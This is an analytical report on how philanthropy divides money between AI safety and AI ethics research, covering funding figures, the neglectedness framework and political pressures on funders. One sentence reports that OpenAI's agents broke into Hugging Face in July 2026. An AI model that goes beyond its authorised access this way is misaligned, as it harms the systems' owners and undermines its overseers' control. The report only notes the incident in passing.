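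The fairest available comparison covers one year of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to safety in 2025, while Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. The safety figure is 3.5 times as large, even if all of Humanity AI's money pays for ethics research and every other safety funder is left out. The gap would be wider with the other safety funders included or Humanity AI's spending on advocacy and culture removed, and narrower with other foundations' grants to AI ethics included. Judging whether ethics is also the more neglected field would require counting public and company money too.

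### Money from AI company shares

Two pools of money from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could soon far exceed all these sums. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. Many employees also intend to give, but most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

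The second fortune belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In 2025 it received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A later tax filing listed assets of $167 billion, which made the foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), relaying a New York Times report.

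The foundation has given away very little of this. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, including just under $2 million for two AI safety projects. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it promised $25 billion in October 2025, with no time frame, and pledged $1 billion over the next year in March 2026. The $1 billion will be shared among health research, the effects of AI on jobs and mental health, and what the foundation calls AI resilience. Resilience covers the safety of models, biological threats and the protection of young users, so it includes both catastrophic risk and present harms. The foundation has not said how much will go to each.

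Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spent 10% a year, that would be about $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a modelled projection and not a commitment.

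The assumed spending rate of 10% a year looks optimistic. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion in a year, which is less than 1% of its assets. If every new donor gave 1% a year, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion a year instead of $37 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Giving money away quickly is also hard, and Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth.

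Still, a small fraction would transform either field. One per cent of $37 billion is $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 and more than three times Humanity AI's average annual pledge. AI safety is better placed to receive the money. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Coefficient Giving is already expanding the organisations it supports so that they can use the money when it arrives. But the new donors are individuals, and nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are courting them too.

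The money would also tie research on AI's dangers more closely to the success of AI companies. Stan points out that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate included Redwood, which runs largely on philanthropy. If donors' wealth consists of AI shares, a fall in those shares would cut the budgets of groups that check the companies' work.

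## Does neglectedness justify declining AI ethics research?

Neglectedness gave catastrophic-risk funders a good reason to support AI safety research in 2015, when only a few small organisations worked on it. It is a weak reason to decline AI ethics research now that safety receives more philanthropic money. The funders' remaining argument is mostly about importance, meaning how much worse a catastrophe would be than the harms AI already causes.

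### The reasons the funders gave

Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first published their reasons in a short 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked what could go wrong, what a donor could pay for and who else was working on the problem. Apart from Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, they found very little being done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, and a few other groups had just started. They counted law, ethics and economics among the subjects a donor could fund, and thought that research on long-term problems might also help with surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment.

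In the 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A dictator or terrorist might misuse such a technology, or the AI might pursue a badly specified goal with great skill. Karnofsky did not think the AI systems of 2016 posed these risks, but he judged the possible damage large enough to outweigh the doubts about timing.

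He also considered the job losses and greater inequality that automation could bring, a harm closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers. He gave it lower priority because it would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, was less likely to become a global catastrophe, and was "somewhat less neglected". Neither text lists discrimination by algorithms as a concern.

Karnofsky also worried that publicity about AI's dangers could lead to premature regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. AI ethics researchers often recommend regulation, so this worry would count against some of their work however little funding they had.

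In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, restated the case in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. He said the organisation had judged AI risk to be very important and mostly neglected by other funders, but was much less sure that its grants could make a difference. It accepted that uncertainty because it expects many of its riskier grants to fail and a few to succeed hugely.

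None of these statements is about fairness research, but one commenter on an effective altruism forum extended the argument to bias and fairness. The commenter expected these problems to be less neglected than existential risk because they are more visible and nearer in time, but gave no budgets to support this. The commenter also gave a separate reason, that extinction matters far more, and granted that this depends partly on accepting longtermism.

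### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three criteria into a formula. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and it credits Coefficient Giving with the original framework. A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the formula splits it into three ratios:

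- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When a donor multiplies the three ratios, the percentage of the problem solved cancels because it is on the bottom of the first and the top of the second. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

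*Against neglectedness*, an essay from within the effective altruism movement, objects that quantities that cancel out of a calculation can't affect its answer. One could just as well multiply and divide by any unrelated number. The algebra is right, but a quantity that cancels can still help with an estimate. A donor who has no idea how much good a dollar does may at least be able to look up a field's budget.

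### Why the next dollar does less in a richer field

The third ratio, neglectedness, depends only on the budget. One more dollar raises the resources of a field with R dollars by 100/R per cent, so a field with ten times the money is one-tenth as neglected. That alone doesn't make the next dollar worth less. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, a 1 per cent increase would solve ten times as much of the problem in the richer field, and this higher tractability would cancel the lower neglectedness.

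80,000 Hours assumes instead that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of a field's resources adds about the same amount of good. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed this rule in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) for fields made up of many separate problems, such as scientific research or lobbying. The rule follows if the problems vary enormously in difficulty and the hard ones are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones.

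Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the cheapest spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, though solving each group does the same amount of good.

The good done is B = k log R + c, where R is everything invested in the field so far, k and c are constants, and log is the natural logarithm. The value of the next dollar is the slope, dB/dR = k/R, so when R is ten times larger, the next dollar does one-tenth as much good. 80,000 Hours uses annual spending for R, which is only a rough substitute.

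Cotton-Barratt warned that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field. It also depends on how researchers choose their problems. In one of his simple models, they worked on 100 problems at once, and doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, instead of the 2 expected under the rule. He doubted that most real fields behave this way. If one did, and the same rate held throughout, extra money would be worth about three times as much in a field with a tenth of the funding.

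### An example with invented budgets

Suppose problems A and B are equally important and tractable, but A receives $1 billion a year and B receives $100 million. For either problem, a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2% of the problem, and each 1% solved is worth 50 units of good. A donor has $1 million to give. Giving it to A raises A's resources by 0.1% and does 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1 unit of good. Giving it to B raises B's resources by 1% and does 10 units.

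| Where the $1 million goes | Resources per year | Increase | Units of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1 |
| Problem B | $100 million | 1% | 10 |
| Problem B after it has grown | $500 million | 0.2% | 2 |
| A subfield of A, counted as its own problem | $20 million | 5% | 50 |

B starts with a tenfold advantage over A, which shrinks to twofold once B has grown to $500 million. The last row could represent audits of language models. If the donor treats these audits as a separate problem, as important and tractable as the others, a gift to audits does 25 times as much good as a gift to B.

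Even the tenfold advantage is small by the standards of 80,000 Hours. It equals two points on the scale the organization uses to score problems. The organization treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100.

### Where one problem ends and another begins

The reversal in the last row comes from how spending is counted, since nobody's budget changed. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for instance, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Someone who wanted to make a problem look more or less pressing could do so by redefining it.

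80,000 Hours recommends measuring importance and neglectedness for the same problem. Audits of language models can't be as important as the whole of A if they are only a part of it. Suppose they account for 2% of A's importance, the same as their share of its money. Then the 50 units become 1, and a gift to audits does no more good than a gift to A in general. To match the 2 units from B after its growth, audits would need 4% of A's importance. A fairness researcher might be able to show that, but would need more evidence than the small budget for audits.

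Safety funders can divide their own field in the same way. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that perhaps most useful activities have no significant project behind them. One example is work on better model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. It attributes these gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications, so a safety subfield can be as short of funding as a fairness subfield even when AI safety as a whole is well funded.

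How each field is defined also determines whose spending counts, and philanthropy provides only part of the money in either field. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty for AI safety in 2016, when he wrote that AI companies and researchers might end up covering everything Open Philanthropy planned to fund.

When 80,000 Hours measures how neglected a problem is, it usually counts only work aimed directly at that problem, and adjusts for indirect work when it assesses tractability. In its example, few people study how to prevent ageing itself, but general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. The same adjustment would lower the scores of both AI safety and AI ethics, because many computer scientists study robustness and transparency for other reasons, and social scientists and lawyers study discrimination whether or not a computer is involved.

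### When early money achieves little

A field's small budget is a reason to fund it only if useful work is ready to be done. *Against neglectedness* points out that people may first have to discover which questions are promising, so the second million dollars can do more than the first. *Gender Shades* shows how this can happen in AI ethics. Buolamwini and Gebru had to build a test set before they could audit face classifiers, and later auditors could have started from theirs.

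Early AI safety had the same difficulty. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the field was so new that there were few obvious ways to help. Karnofsky also found little that was ready to fund in 2016 and expected the work to take a lot of staff time. He argued that philanthropists are well placed to support a field for years while it grows, even if its first projects turn out not to matter. 80,000 Hours adds that trying a new problem yields information, since a problem nobody has worked on may be easier than it looks. It accepts that returns might rise at very small scales but thinks they usually diminish. Both arguments would equally support patient funding of a young branch of AI ethics.

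Some problems are also all or nothing, and *Against neglectedness* gives AI alignment as a possible example. If a superintelligent system that is almost aligned is as deadly as one that isn't aligned at all, partial progress is worth little until the problem is fully solved. Each dollar towards the solution is then equally valuable, however many came before. With AI audits, partial progress is useful in itself. A company that fixes one face classifier helps the people it had been failing, even if every other product stays the same. The logarithmic rule may therefore fit AI ethics better than it fits alignment.

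Cotton-Barratt answers this objection by arguing that donors don't know in advance how hard a problem is. Suppose the solution could cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion, with equal odds for each tenfold step. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million has a one-in-three chance of success, and so does raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. The expected good therefore grows with the logarithm of total spending, even though the actual good arrives all at once. But this argument holds only for a donor who has no better information about the cost. For example, no donor would expect the first $1 million to develop a vaccine and deliver it to the whole world, however neglected the disease.

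### How much extinction counts

The example so far has assumed that the two problems are equally important, which few catastrophic-risk funders believe. In the scoring table that 80,000 Hours uses, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% is worth as much as curing cancer. 80,000 Hours says that it takes a longtermist view, that such comparisons are extremely uncertain, and that people with other values can substitute their own. Its table has columns for extinction risk, economic output, the incomes of the poor and years of healthy life, but none for rights or equal treatment. If a biased program wrongly rejected a woman for a loan, the harm would count only through its effect on her income or health.

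A funder doesn't have to be a longtermist to give extinction great weight. Suppose $100 million lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If it lowered the chance by only one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, at $12.5 million each. Counting 1,000 future people for every person now alive would bring the cost back to $12,500. A funder therefore has to give future generations a lot of weight only if they are less confident that safety grants work. Nobody has measured how much a safety grant lowers the risk, so funders have to rely on judgement.

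Open Philanthropy does cite future generations in its published reasons. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* explains that the AI programme focuses on transformative AI because the programme is part of a "longtermism-motivated portfolio". Open Philanthropy did not apply that standard to all its grants. Its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* forecasts at least $10 million in grants for criminal justice reform, which is not aimed at preventing extinction.

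The organisation could therefore have compared research on biased algorithms with criminal justice reform or malaria prevention, using the values it applied to those causes. Neither of its early texts on AI risk makes that comparison. Research on unfair software in the courts might have ranked below malaria nets, but it would not have had to be ranked against work to prevent human extinction.

### Is safety still the neglected field?

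By the rough estimates available, philanthropic spending on AI safety grew about sixtyfold between 2017 and 2025. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra dollar would now do about one-sixtieth as much good as in 2017, unless the problem has become more important or more tractable. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, Resolution. That is more than Humanity AI's whole pledge averages per year. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it.

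Coefficient Giving thinks the problem has become more important and more tractable. Its staff now believe transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and they see more promising projects than people to carry them out. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) adds that new AI capabilities have given safety researchers better tools. These are good reasons to think the value of a safety dollar has fallen by less than a factor of 60. Coefficient Giving hasn't published an estimate of how much less.

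The same appeal calls AI safety underfunded because climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large. The comparison supports giving more to safety, but it doesn't help a donor choose between safety and ethics, since philanthropy for AI ethics is also tiny beside climate philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also says it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones that Good Ventures, its main donor, would make. Good Ventures declines some promising projects, and some organisations need backers with different affiliations. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a funder recruiting donors, but a well-funded field can plausibly still have underfunded areas.

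AI safety may be shorter on grantmakers than on money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of other funders who take Coefficient Giving's advice, some with billions of dollars to give. If staff time is scarcer than money, much of what a fairness grant takes away from safety work is the time needed to assess it. A safety funder could avoid most of that work by contributing to a fund that already selects fairness grants. But Coefficient Giving could also spend the money on malaria or save it for a later safety project, so a fairness grant would have to do more good than those.

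AI safety has also become better known. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* advises that an extra person probably can't do the most good on problems everyone is already talking about. That favoured AI safety in 2016, but Coefficient Giving now describes AI safety as widely recognised as a global priority. Anyone who passes over fairness research because of its visibility should therefore count visibility against safety research too.

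### "Others will pay" and "it matters less"

A funder who declines a fairness proposal might believe that others will pay for such work, or that the work matters less than preventing a catastrophe. Only the first belief is about neglectedness. Karnofsky expressed both beliefs about job losses when he called them "somewhat less neglected" and less extreme in their potential damage.

Funders who decline to support AI ethics research because others already fund it would have a reason to step in if every other donor left. Funders who decline because they think safety is 1,000 times as important might still stay away. If safety received $500 million a year and the two fields were equally tractable, ethics funding would have to fall below $500,000 a year before the next dollar did more good there. At that ratio, realistic changes in either budget would hardly affect the decision.

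"Others will pay" can also mean that another donor would fund the particular project this one declines, but a well-funded field may still contain projects that nobody else will support. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors would solve a problem anyway, and whether they neglect it for bad reasons. A company has a commercial reason to fix a face classifier that fails its customers. It has less reason when the customer is an employer or a police force and the errors fall on job applicants or suspects. That is a bad reason for neglect, so outside audits are a better use of philanthropy than they would seem from the size of the whole field. Future generations have even less influence than a rejected job applicant because they can't complain, vote or sue, and 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument for them, since it thinks society dramatically undervalues their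 interests.

The view that AI ethics research matters less fits Coefficient Giving's recent choices better than the view that others will fund it. If neglectedness were decisive, growth in safety funding should have lowered the priority of AI safety, but AI's share of the organisation's giving is rising. Muehlhauser's rule for governance grants doesn't depend on other people's budgets either, so a fairness researcher applying under it would gain little by showing that her field is poorly funded. Open Philanthropy would support work on immediate problems if it had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI. Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* says that most of these grants went to people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy for longtermism.

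## Did politics and reputation keep funders away?

Concern for its reputation has shaped the grants Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) makes, but there is little evidence that it passed over AI ethics research for fear of being labelled left-wing. Its main donor seems to have been warier of the right than of the left. Wanting credibility with machine-learning researchers and security officials explains some of its choices better, though funding fairness research would hardly have hurt its standing with the researchers. Politics matters more now than when the early funders made their choices. The US government has turned against work on algorithmic discrimination since 2025, and against effective altruism as well in 2026.

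### Why a fairness grant might look partisan

Many Americans see fairness research as left-wing. Aaronson placed almost all of the AI ethics camp on the political left, and one commenter on an effective altruism forum called it "political to the hilt" but later withdrew the remark. A funder that wants Congress to act on AI needs both parties to listen, so it might avoid a field with that reputation even if it admired the research.

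The reasons that Karnofsky and Muehlhauser published concern the size of the danger and how many other people were working on it, not politics or reputation. Muehlhauser did discuss party politics after the 2024 election, when his team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy grants. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk through policy is not inherently a liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He added that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre, and that the policymakers they knew mostly were too.

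A funder in that position might worry that fairness grants would tilt its field further left, but this is an inference that Muehlhauser didn't draw. He also warned that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined a project were wrong.

Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform count against the idea that a general fear of looking left-wing kept it away from AI ethics. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* lists $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice between 2016 and 2018, and $4.44 million to JustLeadershipUSA, whose president has called for defunding the police. Open Philanthropy was building its AI programme during those years. But a funder could be relaxed about looking left-wing in criminal justice and still be careful about it in AI policy.

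### Was the donor avoiding the right?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre because Dustin Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with the right. Habryka called this account speculative and said he had pieced it together from things he had heard.

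He did not think the staff shared this aversion. He thought many of them would have loved to fund more groups on the right, and that they could still support explicitly bipartisan ones. His example was Horizon, which places fellows with both Democrats and Republicans in Congress. But he thought Horizon might lose its funding if it became closely associated with Republicans, and would not face that risk if it became associated with Democrats. A second critic agreed, and thought even many of the "bipartisan" projects leaned left.

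Muehlhauser said the claim went much too far. He confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He wrote that the boundary was fuzzy and that other donors were available. His team had looked for right-of-centre groups for years and regularly recommended them to those donors, who had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, for such work. But he said the team had found only a few groups that seemed likely to reduce catastrophic risk enough to meet its standard.

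Habryka doubted that other donors could fill the gap, because he estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied that the share was so high, particularly for his own team, and Habryka granted that it might be much lower there. Habryka also thought that Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of Open Philanthropy's earlier choices. If so, the failed search is weak evidence that good groups didn't exist, since conservatives who expected a refusal would not have applied.

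Neither man is neutral, since Open Philanthropy had cut most of its support for Habryka's organisation and Muehlhauser was speaking about his employer's largest donor. But they agree that Good Ventures had some limit on right-wing AI policy work, and neither describes a matching limit on the left. The donor was therefore avoiding a right-wing label, whereas a fairness grant would have brought a left-wing one. Open Philanthropy's staff could still have avoided fairness work for the sake of their Republican contacts, but nobody in this exchange reports that they did.

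Good Ventures has since loosened its limit. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

There is better evidence that a donor's reputation can affect grants when the subject is strange. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It said its leaders had too little time and energy for so many causes and wanted to concentrate on those in which they "feel more bought in".

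The statement doesn't mention reputation, but Habryka suspected it was a large part of the explanation. He suggested in a public discussion that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that were "weird" or might harm their public image. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought such grants hurt the whole movement, not just the two of them. He later withdrew his agreement, saying readers had misunderstood it. He also called "PR risk" too narrow a description, since an awkward grant took up his energy and attention, caused him stress and reduced his political influence.

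One of his examples was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Moskovitz thought the subject was worth studying. But he feared it would encourage people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, even though AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He hoped a different donor would fund the research.

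Another participant said the abandoned subjects they knew of included wild animals, shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds. Most people would find these odd things to spend a fortune on. An audit of a lending program carries no such risk of ridicule, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations openly support AI ethics research. The withdrawal shows that Moskovitz would give up work he valued when defending it became too burdensome, but it doesn't suggest that fairness research was the kind of work he found hard to defend.

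### Credibility with researchers and officials

Funders needed machine-learning researchers to take AI safety seriously despite its transhumanist origins. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which avoided talk of superintelligence, suited that audience.

Moskovitz's worry about *Terminator* is the clearest statement of this motive from a funder. The motive also fits Muehlhauser's view that most of the concrete progress on the worst risks, including chip export controls, came from people who worked for years mostly behind the scenes. He still wanted people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue their case loudly.

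Habryka said that anyone seeking Open Philanthropy's money for long-term risks had to be someone who would not say strange or controversial things in public, and that most of the people who had shaped the AI safety field could no longer get funding for the work they cared about most. The second critic said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk to policymakers, probably because it considered the people involved too inexperienced. Muehlhauser, however, said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it fundamentally, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all.

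Some effective altruists sought standing with security officials by taking government jobs themselves. Jason Matheny, then at an American intelligence research agency, told an effective altruism forum in 2017 that people in even fairly junior government posts could "wield incredible influence", according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. He later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls.

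The credibility motive explains why a funder might drop work on digital minds or prefer a cautious spokesman, but it doesn't explain well why one would pass over fairness research, which already had the standing among computer scientists that AI safety lacked. Even *Concrete Problems* speaks well of fairness research. Paying for audits might have made a catastrophic-risk funder look more sober to machine-learning researchers. Security officials were probably less interested in biased hiring software than in export controls, but grants for fairness research wouldn't necessarily have put them off.

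### The US government turns against fairness work

In 2025 the Trump administration gave funders a stronger political reason to avoid AI ethics research. The president signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only AI systems that "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" (Genevieve Smith, *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, 2026).

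The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing guidance on 11 December 2025. Agencies must check whether a language model follows two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and companies whose models fail could lose their contracts, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The guidance still allows bias to be measured, and GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that vendors must supply their scores on tests of accuracy and bias. But a check for ideological neutrality tests for political slant, whereas *Gender Shades* compared error rates between groups of people. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors can evaluate themselves, so enforcement may also be light.

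Officials were more openly hostile to laws against discrimination by algorithms. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, called such state laws "ideological meddling". The administration's March 2026 framework for national AI legislation recommends that federal law override state AI laws. Smith notes that the framework lists seven priorities but omits algorithmic bias and discrimination.

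A left-wing reputation may also have become a financial risk for nonprofits in general. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) cites a New York Post report that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. If the report is right, foundations have a practical reason to keep fairness programmes small or quiet.

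This could explain why a funder that had never supported fairness research would hesitate to start, but it can't explain the choices funders made before 2025.

### Attacks on the safety funders

Safety funders were drawn into a political fight even though they had avoided fairness work. According to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, the open feud of September 2026 began when the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The secretary of war called the philosophy "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in Hindustan Times. Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that a White House memo described the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian.

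The same memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Good Ventures had apparently stopped funding work on shrimp two years earlier, but opponents still used the awkward cause against the movement.

Officials mostly attacked the movement and its ideas, while conservative media and campaigners named its donors and grantees. The Washington Examiner attacked Horizon, the group that Muehlhauser had cited as proof that Good Ventures paid for work with Republicans. Fox News attacked Coefficient Giving over its criminal justice grants, which the organisation said had ended in 2021. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, claimed that the movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years and had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide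 them cover". That figure includes political causes and lobbying as well as grants, so it can't be compared with spending on AI safety research.

Some Trump allies were suspicious of even a pro-Trump campaign for AI regulation. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2026 Humans First relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some of his other allies still wondered whether the group was a front for wealthy effective altruists. Kremer said it had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was.

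These critics objected to predictions of doom, calls for regulation, and donors who support Democrats. Moskovitz's own politics and past grants were enough for them to call a funder left-wing, even without a fairness grant. Staying out of fairness work didn't win the movement support on the left either. The New Republic is critical of the administration, but it also argues that effective altruism gives the very rich a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power.

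### Did keeping a distance help at all?

Some senior officials came to share the funders' concern about advanced AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted more government oversight of AI models. In May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order on reviewing the models, but Trump later signed a weaker version at Bessent and Wiles's urging, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Years of research presented as a security matter, unconnected to fairness, may have made oversight easier for Republicans to accept. But Bessent was worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, and he could have reached that view by following what new models could do.

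World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, relaying a Washington Post report of 6 October 2026, says the administration and its allies adopted some of the safety advocates' proposals while pushing the advocates aside. Sacks argued that professional auditors, rather than nonprofits, should check AI companies. He had already said that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, was too close to Anthropic to count as independent.

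A record of fairness grants could have made things worse, for example by drawing attention from the Treasury officials reportedly reviewing left-leaning groups. But it might also have won civil-rights allies who would have defended the safety organisations. No comparable funder tried both approaches, so the size of either effect is a guess.

Funders' political incentives may soon change again. Democrats won Congress on 3 November 2026 and take over its committees in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*. A funder would then probably lose less goodwill among the people who write AI laws by making a fairness grant, though the president could still veto those laws and would still control the agencies.

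## Did effective-altruist money split the two fields?

Money from effective altruists helped build AI safety into a community with its own forums, courses and prizes, but nobody has shown that it caused the split with AI ethics. The two fields had different origins before the large grants began. The money may have deepened the division, because it let safety researchers make careers outside the universities and journals they would otherwise have shared with ethics researchers. Stories about extinction don't seem to make the public care less about bias, though public opinion is weak evidence of what students and legislators choose to work on.

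### The charge

Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, made the accusation in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), shortly after Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX went bankrupt. She wrote that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and that "research priorities follow the funding". Her examples included student-recruitment grants and campus groups that taught AI safety at universities such as Stanford. She also pointed to a safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, sponsored by FTX's charitable fund, that advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, an amount she had not seen in any academic discipline.

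Gebru blamed the same donors for harmful products. In her account, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 set off a race to build ever larger models, and Anthropic raised $704 million, mostly from effective-altruist billionaires. Here she mixes philanthropy with investment in companies. She also defines the movement too broadly, since her evidence linking the investor Peter Thiel to effective altruism is a talk he gave at one of its conferences.

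Gebru and Émile Torres, a former AI safety researcher, widened the argument in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper's subtitle links the promise of utopia through AGI to eugenics. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit is at most half the reason AI companies pursue AGI. Torres attributes the rest to a belief that superintelligence will bring either utopia or extinction, and says that AI safety and the leading AI companies both grew out of that belief.

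Reporters extended the charge to AI policy in Washington. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A week later, Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared there, most of them linked to effective altruism.

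The charge contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Money created a separate field with its own forums, courses and prizes.
- That field drew students and policymakers away from present harms.
- The money made the division deeper than the ideas required.

### How the safety community grew

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton examined how the AI safety field was built, studying four kinds of activity. The abstract of Ahmed's talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists these as web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

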